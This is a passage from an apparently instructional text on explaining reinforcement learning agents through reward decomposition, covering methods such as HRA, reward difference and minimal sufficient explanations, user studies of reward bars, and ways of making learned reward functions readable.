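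In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent should have moved up, but it moved right into the wall and stayed there until the episode ran out. Its reward bars showed a large amount of gold for every move except the one that would end the episode. HRA had updated the gold component as though the agent would go for the gold next, and the treasure component as though it would take the treasure next. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a 15-point treasure is worth 14.85 points if the agent takes it one step later, so any gold forecast above 0.15 points makes waiting look better. The same calculation applies on the next step, so the agent never collects either reward.

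The odd gold bar helped the researchers find the fault because they knew the true values. An ordinary user would more likely conclude that the agent was waiting for gold.

Later work has continued to use HRA. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) trained its reward components with HRA after checking in a simulated highway that it learned about as well as an agent with an undivided reward. The reward bars could still be misleading, because Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that HRA's components can misdescribe its policy even when the policy performs well. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson and colleagues, who tested reward bars on people without AI training, pointed to decomposed SARSA as the way to learn them. When a study's participants predict an agent's behavior wrongly, the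 learning rule may be at fault, so it is worth checking which one the study used before blaming them.

### Comparing two actions

Two sets of reward bars side by side leave the reader to do the subtraction. The *reward difference explanation* (RDX) does it for them. For actions A and B in state s,

Δ_c(s, A, B) = Q_c(s, A) − Q_c(s, B)

A positive number is a reason for A, and a negative number is a reason for B. Suppose the robot prefers route A to route B in another house, with these differences:

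| Component | A compared with B | In the short explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival time | +7 | Yes |
| Battery | +4 | Yes |
| Smoothness | +2 | No |
| Closeness to people | −8 | Yes |
| Noise | −1 | No |
| **Total** | **+4** | |

The last column shows the *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX), which keeps only enough components to establish why A wins. To find it, first add up everything that counts against A. This is the disadvantage:

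d = Σ |Δ_c| over the components with Δ_c < 0 = 8 + 1 = 9

The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of components whose differences add up to more than d. Arrival time alone gives 7, which isn't enough, and time with smoothness gives exactly 9, which still doesn't exceed the disadvantage. Time with battery gives 11, so MSX⁺ is time and battery. (If several sets of the same size qualify, the one with the largest sum wins. In practice, a program takes the largest advantages one by one until they exceed d.)

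The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why both of these advantages were needed. Leaving out the smaller one gives the *just-insufficient advantage*:

v = (sum of MSX⁺) − (smallest member of MSX⁺) = 11 − 4 = 7

MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages that add up to more than v. Closeness to people, at 8, exceeds v by itself, so the explanation shows three of the five bars. In words, the robot chose A because A is faster and uses less battery, although it passes closer to people. The time saved alone would not have been enough.

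Sometimes the method doesn't shorten the explanation, because all the components are needed. When A is at least as good as B on every component, both parts are empty and the explanation is that A has no disadvantages.

Erwig and colleagues introduced the RDX and the positive half of the MSX, and Juozapaitis and colleagues added the negative half. In the fruit game, moving right had disadvantages totaling 0.20 compared with moving up, and its three largest advantages totaled 0.22, so three fruit locations were enough to explain the choice. Compared with moving left, its disadvantages totaled about 0.12, and one fruit location worth 0.14 outweighed them. Across all pairs of actions, a single component was enough in the vast majority of cases. This is encouraging, but the game's components are almost all separate pieces of fruit, and a household robot's components may conflict more often.

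Comparing only two actions also keeps the explanation short. Omar Khan, Pascal Poupart and James Black proposed an earlier kind of minimal explanation in 2009, but it usually needs more reasons because it has to show that an action is better than every alternative. The drawback of comparing pairs is that an owner who also wonders about a third route needs a second explanation.

The MSX selects components by how much they affected the choice, and these may not be the ones the reader cares about. The parents of the sleeping baby would want to see the noise bar, but the MSX leaves it out. A missing bar also doesn't mean that the component is unimportant to the robot. If the difference in closeness were −5 instead of −8, the total disadvantage would be 6 and arrival time alone would outweigh it. Battery would then disappear from the explanation, even though route A would save as much battery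 as before. A sensible display would either let people open the full RDX or always show certain bars.

### Bars, sentences and pictures

Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface in which the user loads one or more trained agents and a saved trajectory, then steps through it. At each state, the user can view the component Q-values and pick two actions to compare through the RDX and MSX. The researchers designed the interface for reinforcement learning experts, whom they expected to benefit first, and their case studies are about debugging. In the Lunar Lander game, for instance, HRA predicted large positive values for components that can only deduct points. They traced this to Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, which had introduced small positive errors early in training that later updates amplified. The problem would probably not have been visible in the total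 Q-value.

Engineers remain an important audience for these explanations. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey for people who design radio systems, covers drQ, the RDX and the MSX. Saulières reproduces an RDX chart from a 2021 robotics study by Iucci and colleagues, in which a robot working alongside a person chooses between two speeds. The chart compares the speeds on four reward components.

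Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, tried several displays on two simulated robots. One was a robot arm with a suction cup that picked coloured cubes from a table also holding bowls, with reward components for colour and shape. The other was a flying robot looking for a place to land, with components for colour and flatness. Each action was a whole movement, such as "pick up whatever is at this point", because a person in a kitchen may ask why a robot chose a plate over a bowl but is unlikely to ask about the angles of its joints. Explaining whole movements also avoids some ambiguity, since an explanation of "move left" doesn't show which object the robot is going for if several lie to the left of its gripper.

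For each component, the network predicts a Q-value at every pixel of the robot's camera image. This gives one map of where the robot expects to do well on shape and another of where it expects to do well on colour. The robot chooses the point with the highest total. A bar chart then compares this point with the best point for shape alone and the best point for colour alone. These alternatives are useful because they show what the robot would have picked if only one component counted.

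The arm made the best available choice about 91% of the time, compared with 88% for an otherwise similar agent trained on the undivided reward, so splitting the reward didn't harm its performance. The explanations appear only as worked examples.

A program writes the sentences by filling in templates using the bars. One template is used to say that the robot chose an object because of one property and not because of another. This can mislead if the second property counted against the choice, since "not because of" makes it sound irrelevant. For the delivery robot, "because of arrival time, not because of closeness to people" would conceal that the robot will pass closer to someone. "Despite closeness to people" would be more accurate.

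Lu and colleagues also gave the numbers to ChatGPT so that people could ask follow-up questions. In their published example, the robot picks one blue cube over another, and the prompt lists the difference in shape as −0.09, but the component values given beside it (0.516 and 0.426) make the difference +0.09. ChatGPT explained the choice fluently without mentioning the discrepancy. It was answering from the text in the prompt, so a mistake in the numbers can end up in a readable explanation.

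### Parts that confuse or mislead

Even correct component Q-values can explain a decision poorly if the reward is split badly. The simplest problem is too many parts. When Juozapaitis and colleagues fully separated the Lunar Lander reward, they got eight components. An MSX may show only two or three for a given decision, but the next decision can involve others, so the user eventually has to learn all eight names.

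Grouping the parts under efficiency and comfort, as before, needs no new training because component Q-values can be added together. Compared with route B, route A then scores +11 on efficiency and −7 on comfort, although the comfort total doesn't show that route A has the smoother ride.

Parts can also overlap. Time and battery use both increase with the length of the trip, so an owner who reads that A is better on time and battery may count two separate advantages when A is just shorter. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more artificial example of a game in which an agent loses points for meeting a monster and gains points for finding treasure. One split could put the whole monster penalty and half the treasure reward in the first part, and the other half of the treasure reward in the second. The parts add up to the correct total, but neither "monster" nor "treasure" would be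 a good name for the first part.

The split also determines how short an MSX can be, because an MSX is minimal only for a particular list of components. Suppose the designer divides closeness into closeness to adults and closeness to children, each with a difference of −4. The just-insufficient advantage is still 7, so both components are now needed to exceed it. The explanation grows from three bars to four, even though the robot and its reward have not changed.

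*Shaping rewards* cause a different problem. Designers add them to give an agent credit for progress, because a reward that arrives only at the end is hard to learn from. Lunar Lander gives 100 points for a safe landing and deducts 100 for a crash, but it also has four shaping components, for the craft's angle, its legs' contact with the ground, its distance to the landing pad, and its speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the shaping components governed nearly every decision. Close to the pad, where avoiding a crash ought to matter most, the MSX consisted of speed and distance to the pad.

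An engineer could use this finding because it means the agent is mostly pursuing the designer's hints rather than the outcome they were meant to encourage. A passenger who asked whether the craft was trying not to crash would struggle to understand it. Renaming the speed component "safety" would make the explanation friendlier but inaccurate.

The name of a reward part can unintentionally suggest more than the part measures. In the landing task, Lu and colleagues count a spot as flat if it slopes by no more than 5 degrees, whether or not the surface could hold the robot's weight. "Colour" in that task means any colour except grey, while in the picking task it means position in the rainbow, with red scoring lowest and purple highest. Someone who reads that the arm chose a cube "because of its colour" could reasonably think it had been told to find blue ones.

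The "shape" score depends on more than the shape of the object being picked up, because a component Q-value also covers everything that follows the action. In the ChatGPT example, the chosen blue cube has a shape score of 0.516 and a red cube has 0.745, although picking up either cube earns the same shape reward. The difference must come from errors in the network's estimates or from what it predicts for later picks.

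The delivery robot's "closeness to people" has the same weakness. It counts seconds within a metre, so the robot can rush past somebody 1.1 metres away without losing any points. A label such as "seconds within a metre of a person" is clumsier, but it would let an owner notice the gap. Designers could at least put the measurement next to the name.

Finally, a bar doesn't show what in the scene produced it. If the closeness bar reads −8, the robot may have detected a person on the sofa or mistaken a coat stand for one. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a central limitation of reward decomposition, along with the need to know the reward's structure before training. Its method learns which parts of the input each component depends on. It looks for parts that are enough to predict the component's reward, contain as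 little else as possible, and overlap little with those used for other components. Lu, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an agent can learn to act well from these parts alone. They supplied the component rewards in those tests and left the harder case, in which the agent must also discover the components, for future work.

### Parts that an algorithm discovers

Sometimes only the total reward is available, as when an agent learns from the score of a video game. An algorithm can then try to discover the components, but it needs a criterion for a good split, because infinitely many splits add up to the same total. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, mention two useless splits. One gives every component an equal share of each reward, and the other gives everything to the first component.

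Their own criterion is that an agent pursuing one component should collect as little as possible of the others. They tested it on a 5-by-5 grid with a reward in each corner. When they asked for two components, the algorithm divided the grid into halves. With three, it put the top two corners together and separated the bottom two. With four, it gave each corner its own component. The researchers chose the number of components in advance, and what "component 2" meant depended on that choice. Some training runs failed by putting all four corners into one component, although the researchers found a setting that made this much less common.

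Lin and colleagues use a different criterion. Each component should depend on as little of the state as possible, and different components should depend on different parts of it. In the monster-and-treasure game, the algorithm was given only the total reward but learned to separate the two sources. The total is zero both when nothing happens and when the agent finds treasure worth 2 points and meets the monster for −2, but the algorithm could distinguish the two cases. In the second, it estimated 1.92 for treasure and −1.84 for the monster.

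Rewards in Atari video games split less cleanly. In Gopher, the agent earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. One component mostly tracked holes and the other mostly tracked gophers. But in the published examples, about a quarter of the reward for catching a gopher came from the hole component, so any name for that component would be slightly wrong.

The algorithm doesn't supply names anyway. It produces a first component and a second one, and swapping them leaves the total unchanged. The paper gives an accidental demonstration of how confusing this can be. In its account of the driving game UpNDown, one paragraph links the first component to jumping on cars, and a later paragraph links it to hitting flags. (The two may describe different training runs.)

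Naming the components requires looking at what each one responds to. Lin and colleagues used saliency maps, pictures that mark the parts of the screen each component is most sensitive to. This seems to work reasonably well for "gopher" and "hole", but inferring a purpose from a saliency map can go wrong, as Lu and colleagues note in their 2024 paper. In the game Breakout, saliency maps had suggested that an agent was aiming at a tunnel through the bricks. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks near the tunnel, the pattern vanished, which counted against this interpretation. A name given to a discovered component is also a hypothesis, and it needs testing before it appears under a bar.

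One way round the problem is to collect people's judgements separately for each objective. *LEMUR* (2026) learns one reward model from each stream of preference feedback while training a set of policies that make different trade-offs between the objectives. It contrasts this with methods developed mostly for language models, which learn the separate scores first and combine them afterwards. *LEMUR* is a training method, but it could help with explanation because each component would be named from the start after the objective people were judging. Even then, the network might learn to measure something else that tends to accompany that objective, much as the imaginary car from earlier learned to reward braking when a dashboard light was on.

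### Adding time, and splitting a reward after training

A noise bar of −6 could stand for six loud seconds outside the nursery at the start of the trip or six in the study at the end. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) notes that component explanations don't show when rewards are expected, and divides the Q-value by future time step instead. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines the two approaches by estimating how much of each component the agent expects at each step. For the delivery robot, this would turn each bar into a row of smaller ones. The parents could then see that the noise would come in the first few seconds, but they would have many more numbers to read.

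*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also divides rewards by component and by time, but the split doesn't have to be planned before training. A language model identifies the components in the reward function's code and rewrites the code to return them separately. A second model checks the result, and a third suggests repairs if something fails. The system then simulates what the trained agent would do and adds up each component over the simulation. This works without retraining, even if the agent was trained on a single total, but it requires a simulator that matches the real task.

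The test case is a set of four connected water tanks with two pumps. The agent has to keep the two lower tanks at levels set by an operator. It loses points for errors in either level and, to a lesser extent, for abrupt changes to the pumps. In one example, the explanation showed that the agent expected to correct the second tank first and then bring both closer to their targets. This might be useful to an operator who saw the first tank's level temporarily move away from its target.

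Kim and colleagues tested the system on 90 questions they generated, and the best version matched 97.5% of them to the right kind of explanation. They tested its code-writing on 10 requests for alternative ways of controlling the pumps, which is a different task from splitting a reward. A program can easily check that the parts add up to the original reward, but it is harder for it to check that their names fit what they measure. The researchers relied on examples to evaluate the finished explanations, so the evaluation doesn't show whether operators would understand them.

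Some agents keep objectives such as time and comfort separate instead of combining them into one fixed reward, so that a user can choose the balance. *TREX* (Rajapakse et al., 2026) explains such agents by tracing their trade-offs to particular stretches of behaviour, and tests the method on simulated bodies that learn to run or swim. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be to show the owner which parts of past deliveries account for the robot's preference for comfort over speed.

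Designers will find little in the literature to show which of the many variants works best. Saulières counts 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, and only 55 of them compare their explanations with those of another method.

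## What reward bars did for people without AI training

The most detailed test of reward bars on people without AI training took place in a lab at Oregon State University in autumn 2018. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reported the first results, and *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gave the full analysis a year later. The researchers recruited 124 people at the university, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. But 63 were engineering students and 97 had spent at least ten hours playing real-time strategy games, so the participants were probably more comfortable with charts and points than most people who might own a delivery robot.

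Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controls a tank in the middle of a map. The map's four quadrants hold forts, towns, cities and other tanks, some friendly and some hostile, and the agent has to attack something every turn. It gains points for damage to enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its friends. The reward has six components because damaging and destroying are scored separately for enemy forts, for friendly forts, and for towns and cities.

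The researchers compared four groups. The first saw only the game and the score. The second also saw saliency maps, which showed how much the agent's forecasts changed when a property of an object, such as its size or health, changed. The third saw reward bars, six for each of the four possible attacks, and the fourth saw both bars and maps.

All participants worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. Then they saw what the agent did and their group's explanation of it. To predict correctly, they therefore had to use explanations of earlier decisions. At the end, they described in writing how the agent worked.

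### How the researchers scored a description

The written descriptions gave each participant a *mental-model score*, a measure of how well they understood the agent. Two researchers marked a fifth of the answers independently, agreed 90.2% of the time, and left the rest to one of them. The main entries in the marking scheme were these:

| What the description says about the agent | Points |
|---|---|
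| It follows a consistent rule | 25 |
| It tries to maximise its score | 25 |
| It attacks enemies rather than friends | 25 |
| It prefers large targets | 12.5 |
| It prefers healthy targets | 12.5 |
| It passes up enemy tanks, or does little to protect its allies | +10 |
| It expects penalties that it shouldn't expect | +10 |
| It plans ahead, or gets reckless when it is about to die | +5 each |
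| It pursues some other objective, or tries to preserve itself | −15 each |
| Smaller misunderstandings of the rules, the agent or the explanation | −5 each |

Someone who wrote that the agent always goes for the most points, shoots enemies instead of friends, and tries to stay alive would score 25 + 25 + 25 − 15 = 60.

A participant could score 100 without naming any of the six reward components or knowing which one mattered most. The score measures general understanding of the agent, and its reward is only part of that. The scoring scheme may also have favoured the people who saw bars. The researchers introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, which strongly hints that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this goal, 36 had seen bars.

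People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = .005). The published analysis of variance implies an average gap of about 23 points, while individual scores typically differed from their group's average by about 31 points. No other group scored significantly higher than the group with no explanation, so the bars didn't clearly help on their own.

The researchers then pooled the groups to look at each explanation separately. The 62 people who saw bars, with or without maps, scored higher than the 62 who didn't (p = .0123). The same comparison for saliency maps was only marginally significant (p = .0858). The two groups with bars had a higher share of engineering students (59% and 66%) than the other two (39% each). This probably doesn't explain much of the difference, because the overall correlation between studying engineering and the score was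 only 0.08.

Gaming experience correlated with better descriptions among people who saw neither explanation (0.44) or only saliency maps (0.31), but not among those who saw reward bars. The bars may have given newcomers information that gamers could work out for themselves. This is tentative, because each group had only about 30 people.

### The "paranoia" that eight people noticed

The agent's forecasts contained a mistake that the researchers called paranoia. Even when the agent was about to attack an enemy, the bars often showed large expected losses from harming friendly units, although the trained agent never seemed to attack one if it had any alternative. The mistake came from training with decomposed SARSA, which counts the agent's random exploratory moves, including random attacks on friendly units.

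Eight participants mentioned the paranoia in their final descriptions, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, the chance of this would be only about 0.3%. The researchers picked this pattern out of 18 kinds of statement after marking the answers, so the evidence is a little weaker than it looks. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have found the mistake so directly without the bars, because an undivided Q-value would have hidden it.

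The other 54 people who saw the bars didn't mention the error. Some may have noticed it without writing it down, since the final question only asked for the steps in the agent's method. But only about one in eight of those who saw the bars reported the error, even though they were mostly technical students in a quiet lab, with up to eight minutes for each decision after the first. People glancing at a robot's bars at home would presumably do worse.

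Noticing the error also did not tell participants what caused it. One participant wrote that the AI seemed afraid of being given a map with four friendly forts. That was a sensible guess from the bars, but the participant could not have learned from the screen about the random moves during training. Someone else might have concluded that the designers had set the penalty for friendly fire too high, but changing it would have been the wrong repair, because the reward function was fine and the forecasts were wrong.

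The best description in the study connected the paranoia to the agent's behaviour. Its writer thought the agent attacked the largest and healthiest base to take as much damage as possible, because surviving longer might mean having to harm its allies. This participant had never taken an AI course and saw both the reward bars and the maps.

Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent attacked recklessly when it was close to death. Of the 15 people who pointed this out, 10 had seen the maps.

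### Describing the agent and predicting it

The bars did much less for prediction. Accuracy depended heavily on the decision, and no group got better over the 14 decisions. Some of them followed a pattern:

| Decisions | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of the people with no explanation predicted correctly |
| 6, 9 and 11 | People with both explanations did worst, and people with no explanation did best |
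| 10 and 12 | The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group got above 25% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | An enemy tank was on the map, and the two groups with bars did best |

At decision 6, a participant with no explanation correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations considered the agent's own health, then who was a friend or an enemy, then the agent's preference for healthy enemies, and picked the wrong quadrant. Anderson and colleagues attribute results like this to too much information.

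Everyone who had seen only reward bars got Decision 10 wrong. The researchers suggest that these people needed the saliency maps to realise how much the agent's own health affected its choice.

The tank decisions are the best evidence that bars can help with prediction. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. Many people expected it to rescue a friendly city from a tank, as a human player might. Only 19 people predicted decision 4 correctly, and about two-thirds of them had seen bars. None of the six reward components was about destroying tanks, so the names under the bars may have helped here as much as the bars' heights.

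People also used the bars in a way the researchers hadn't planned. They imagined what the next bar chart would look like and picked the action with the tallest bars, instead of asking what the agent would do. Participants who saw only bars did this in 3.5 of the 14 decisions on average, compared with 1.0 for those who saw only saliency maps. The bars-only group also referred to the map in front of them less often than any other group (9.1 decisions, against 11.6 for people with no explanation). Forecasting the chart didn't reliably lead to better predictions, though it is a reasonable strategy if the forecast is accurate.

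On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, people who saw bars reported about half a standard deviation more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = .007). The group with both explanations felt more time pressure than the sum of the separate effects of bars and maps would predict (p = .015). According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, that group ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

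The group with both explanations could look at four rows of saliency maps, whereas the group with only maps had one row. Some of the extra burden therefore probably came from the additional maps rather than from interference between bars and maps, but the study can't show how much.

### Asking which reward matters more

Yael Septon and colleagues later asked people directly about the agent's priorities in two experiments, reported in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They recruited 164 people online for each of two games and kept 127 for one and 159 for the other after removing those who rushed or failed an attention check.

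The first game, Highway, is a driving simulation in which agents can earn reward for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. Four agents weighted these differently. One, "Fast and Furious", got 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. The second game is Ms. Pac-Man, whose main character eats pills in a maze while ghosts chase her. After eating a power pill, she can briefly eat the ghosts. Three agents gave different priority to ordinary pills, power pills and ghosts.

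For each agent, participants looked at a few scenes and then compared the reward components in pairs. For example, they judged whether a driving agent put more weight on speed or on being in the right-hand lane, or weighted both equally. Their score was the fraction of comparisons they got right.

The experiment varied how scenes were chosen and how they were shown. Half the participants saw scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that selects moments when the choice of action makes a large difference to the agent's expected reward, and the other half saw scenes sampled at random from the agent's play. Separately, half saw reward bars with a still image of each scene, and the rest saw short videos without bars.

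Bars improved people's answers in both games, whether the program chose scenes with HIGHLIGHTS or at random. The p-values were between .014 and .018 for Highway and below .001 for Ms. Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS made a significant difference only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only among people without bars. Adding it to the bars did not help overall, although it may have helped when two priorities were close. For the Fast and Furious driver, the average score was 0.55 with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, 0.44 with bars and random scenes, 0.26 with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 0.18 with random scenes alone, but the confidence intervals are wide.

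This result favours bars more than the one from the strategy game, but the question was also closer to what the bars display. To say whether Pac-Man prefers pills or ghosts, a person can compare the heights of two bars. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that bars may have been too well suited to the task.

The advantage of having bars may have been so clear in Ms. Pac-Man partly because of how the researchers decided on the right answers. The points for each item weren't enough to show what an agent preferred, because the maze contains so many ordinary pills that they can dominate its play even at one point each. The researchers therefore watched several full games and looked at the agents' Q-values, so people with bars were reading some of the same numbers used to write the answer key. The agents in both games also learned their components with HRA, so their bars could have been misleading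 about their behaviour for the reasons given earlier.

Participants didn't seem to notice how much the bars helped them. In Highway, confidence and satisfaction were similar in all four groups. In Ms. Pac-Man, people who saw random scenes without bars were the least satisfied. But people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos without bars were about as satisfied as people with bars, even though those with bars gave better answers.

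### Showing what would have happened instead

A bar chart tells people that the agent expects more reward from one action than from another, but they have to imagine the events behind the numbers. Amitai, Septon and Amir tried showing those events in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023). Their method, COViz, takes a moment from a drive and shows two possible futures side by side. In one, the car does what the agent chose. In the other, it takes the agent's second choice and then follows the agent's usual policy for seven more steps. For the delivery robot, this would mean watching it go down the hall while a copy of it drives past the sofa.

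Both studies used Highway again, with three agents and the same kind of question about priorities. In the first, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people used the three types other than the plain clips.

| Explanation | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 | Satisfaction out of 7, study 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clips | 0.31 | not tested | 5.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 | 5.06 |
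| Videos of two futures | 0.42 | 0.40 | 4.90 |
| Bars and videos | 0.64 | 0.63 | 5.29 |

Reward bars and videos together significantly outperformed either alone in both studies. (The paper counts scores like 0.42 as better than guessing, which makes sense if people could also answer "indifferent", as in the earlier experiment.) The second study always showed the combination last, so practice could have improved its scores, but the first study didn't have this problem and produced nearly the same result.

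Some of the improvement may have come from the extra bars rather than the videos. People who saw only bars got them just for the action the agent chose, while the combined display also had bars for the rejected action. This let people compare the two sets, which is what a reward difference explanation is for. Testing a group with both sets of bars and no video would have shown whether the comparison helped.

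Reward bars helped people most with a driving agent whose main preferences are easy to confuse. The agent earns reward for being in the right-hand lane and for changing lanes, and it often has to change lanes to reach the right-hand lane. Bars can show these two preferences separately, even when a single move in a video serves both.

The choice of scene also mattered. In a follow-up, the researchers sampled scenes by how often they occurred. Some scenes were uninformative, such as an empty road, where a car behaves much the same whatever its reward function. In these scenes, people shown bars alone or videos alone did worse than a coin toss, and only the combination remained useful.

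The combination worked best, but 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked it last, and one called it too confusing. Twenty-eight ranked the videos of two futures first. In the first study, the plain clips had the highest average satisfaction and the lowest accuracy, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

### Future rewards without names

A more recent experiment suggests that much depends on how the components are named. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating power pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people online, who didn't have to be AI novices, to identify which agent they were looking at. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

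One explanation used a chart and a description to show the total reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, without splitting it into named parts. With it, people identified the agent correctly 34.9% of the time. About two-thirds of the improvement over guessing came from the agent that tried to die, which they identified in 50.5% of cases. People could recognise it because only its expected rewards were negative. For the other three, they had to infer from the size and timing of the rewards whether Pac-Man was after dots, ghosts or survival, and they did little better than chance.

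Most people would probably have got the right answer at once if the same chart had labelled the expected rewards "dots" or "ghosts". They learned very little from the numbers alone. This helps explain why people do so well with bars on questions about priorities, and it also means a poorly chosen name could badly mislead them.

Of the other explanations, a video of the agent in a similar situation during training led to the highest accuracy, at 53.0%. Accuracy was 28.7% with a sentence stating the agent's next action and 22.5%, slightly below chance, with a saliency map. People were often overconfident, and how well they said they understood an explanation did not correspond to their accuracy.

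### What a designer should take from the differences

The studies agree more than their headline results suggest, because they tested different kinds of understanding. Reward bars helped people identify an agent's priorities, helped them somewhat in describing how it works, and only occasionally helped them predict its next move. A manufacturer that wants owners to know that a robot puts distance from people ahead of speed has good reason to show them bars. If owners mainly need to know which way the robot will turn, a demonstration or some practice may work better.

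The value of a good test result also depends on the question asked. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that explanations showing an alternative outcome often contain the answer to the test question, so participants hardly have to think. Reward bars likewise often contain the answer to questions about priorities. A designer testing a display should include at least one question whose answer can't be read directly off the chart, such as what the robot would do in a house with a different layout.

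Whether a second explanation is worth including seems to depend on what it adds. People answered better when videos of two possible futures showed them the events behind the bars. Rows of saliency maps gave people more features to weigh, and in some situations they would have predicted better with no explanation. Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people ask for explanations, and Amitai and colleagues suggest revealing the information in stages. Neither team tested its suggestion, but a household display could reasonably start with a few bars for a decision where the robot gave something up, and play the video if the person presses a button.

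Choosing a display by user vote alone would be a mistake. More than half the people in Amitai's second study ranked the most effective option last, and a product team that relied on satisfaction scores might well have dropped it.

The designer also has to check the bars before anyone sees them. The paranoid agent played well, but its bars were wrong, and most of the people who saw them never mentioned it. An engineer could catch that kind of error without asking users, by comparing each forecast with the rewards the trained agent actually collects.

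## Making a learned reward function readable

Every display described so far relied on a designer who knew the reward's components and could label a bar "arrival time" or "closeness to people". A learned reward function is often a neural network with no named components, so there may be nothing to label. If the delivery robot's manufacturer had trained such a network on customers' choices between video clips, it would have no list of five weights to print and would first have to build something readable.

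Researchers have tried marking the inputs that affect the score, rewriting the reward in a simpler form, learning it as a flow chart from the start, and showing pairs of trajectories with their scores. They have mostly studied whether a readable version can be produced, and almost none of the evidence comes from lay readers. The researchers usually judged the results themselves, and one study used a second neural network in place of a human reader.

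### Marking the inputs that affect the score

Michaud and colleagues applied saliency maps to the reward network. Earlier work had applied them to the agent's policy. For small grids, where each square is one pixel, they calculated the gradient, which is how much the reward would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. For video games, where a single object covers many pixels, they blurred one patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the reward changed. Several more elaborate techniques worked poorly.

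A map shows which pixels the reward is sensitive to, but not what the network computes from them. The researchers therefore used the maps to guess what it computes, then tested the guess with made-up inputs.

In one grid, a goal block appears in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent earns 1 point when it covers the block. Calculating this reward correctly requires an image from before the move, to see where the goal was, and one from after it, to see whether the agent is there. The map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the second image. The researchers guessed that the network had learned to give 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if it isn't. This shortcut works during training because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

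The made-up inputs supported the guess. With the goal deleted from the picture, the network output a reward close to 1, even though the agent had reached nothing. With two goals and the agent standing on one of them, it output a reward close to 0. With many goals, the reward was negative.

The same thing happened in the video game Seaquest, where the most important region was the score display. The display changes at the same time as the reward, so the network only had to detect that the digits had changed. In Breakout, the display updates one step later, and the network relied on the ball instead. Training was also easier for these networks because they learned from the true reward values, without the noise and bias of human feedback.

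The maps were less useful for predicting what an agent would do. When the researchers put goals in both corners of the grid, the learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative otherwise, instead of 1 and 0. Yet agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, since reaching a goal still paid more than not reaching one. In Seaquest, hiding the score made the learned reward much noisier, but an agent trained on it still averaged 540 points, compared with 712 when the score was visible. (The agent trained on the true reward dropped from 1,746 to 934, so the learned reward can't account for the whole loss.)

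A saliency map doesn't distinguish changes in reward that affect the agent's decisions from changes that don't. Doubling every reward affects no decision, while a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best outcomes can alter everything the agent does. The shortcut in the grid could still be disastrous elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it, and the learned reward would send the agent straight to it.

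An owner would probably struggle with a map like this. If it highlighted the sofa, the owner couldn't tell whether the sofa raised or lowered the score, or whether the sofa or the person on it made the difference. The closest evidence from people is the below-chance result for saliency maps in the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, although those maps explained agents, not reward functions.

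### Rewriting the reward without changing the best behaviour

If many differences between rewards have no effect on behaviour, it makes sense to remove them before anyone looks. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, do this with *potential shaping*, a change to a reward function that leaves the ranking of policies as it was:

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

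Here r is the original reward for a move and r′ is the new one. The *potential*, Φ, gives each state a number, which can be any number except that a state where the task ends must have a potential of 0. As before, γ is the discount factor, which is 1 for the delivery robot.

Suppose the robot can be in the kitchen, the hall or the study. Going straight to the study through the living room scores −57, as before. The hall route scores −17 on the way to the hall and −30 from there to the study, for a total of −47. Let the potential be −47 for the kitchen, −30 for the hall and 0 for the study.

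| Move | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to hall | −17 | −30 + 47 = +17 | 0 |
| Hall to study | −30 | 0 + 30 = +30 | 0 |
| Hall back to kitchen | −17 | −47 + 30 = −17 | −34 |
| Kitchen to study through the living room | −57 | 0 + 47 = +47 | −10 |

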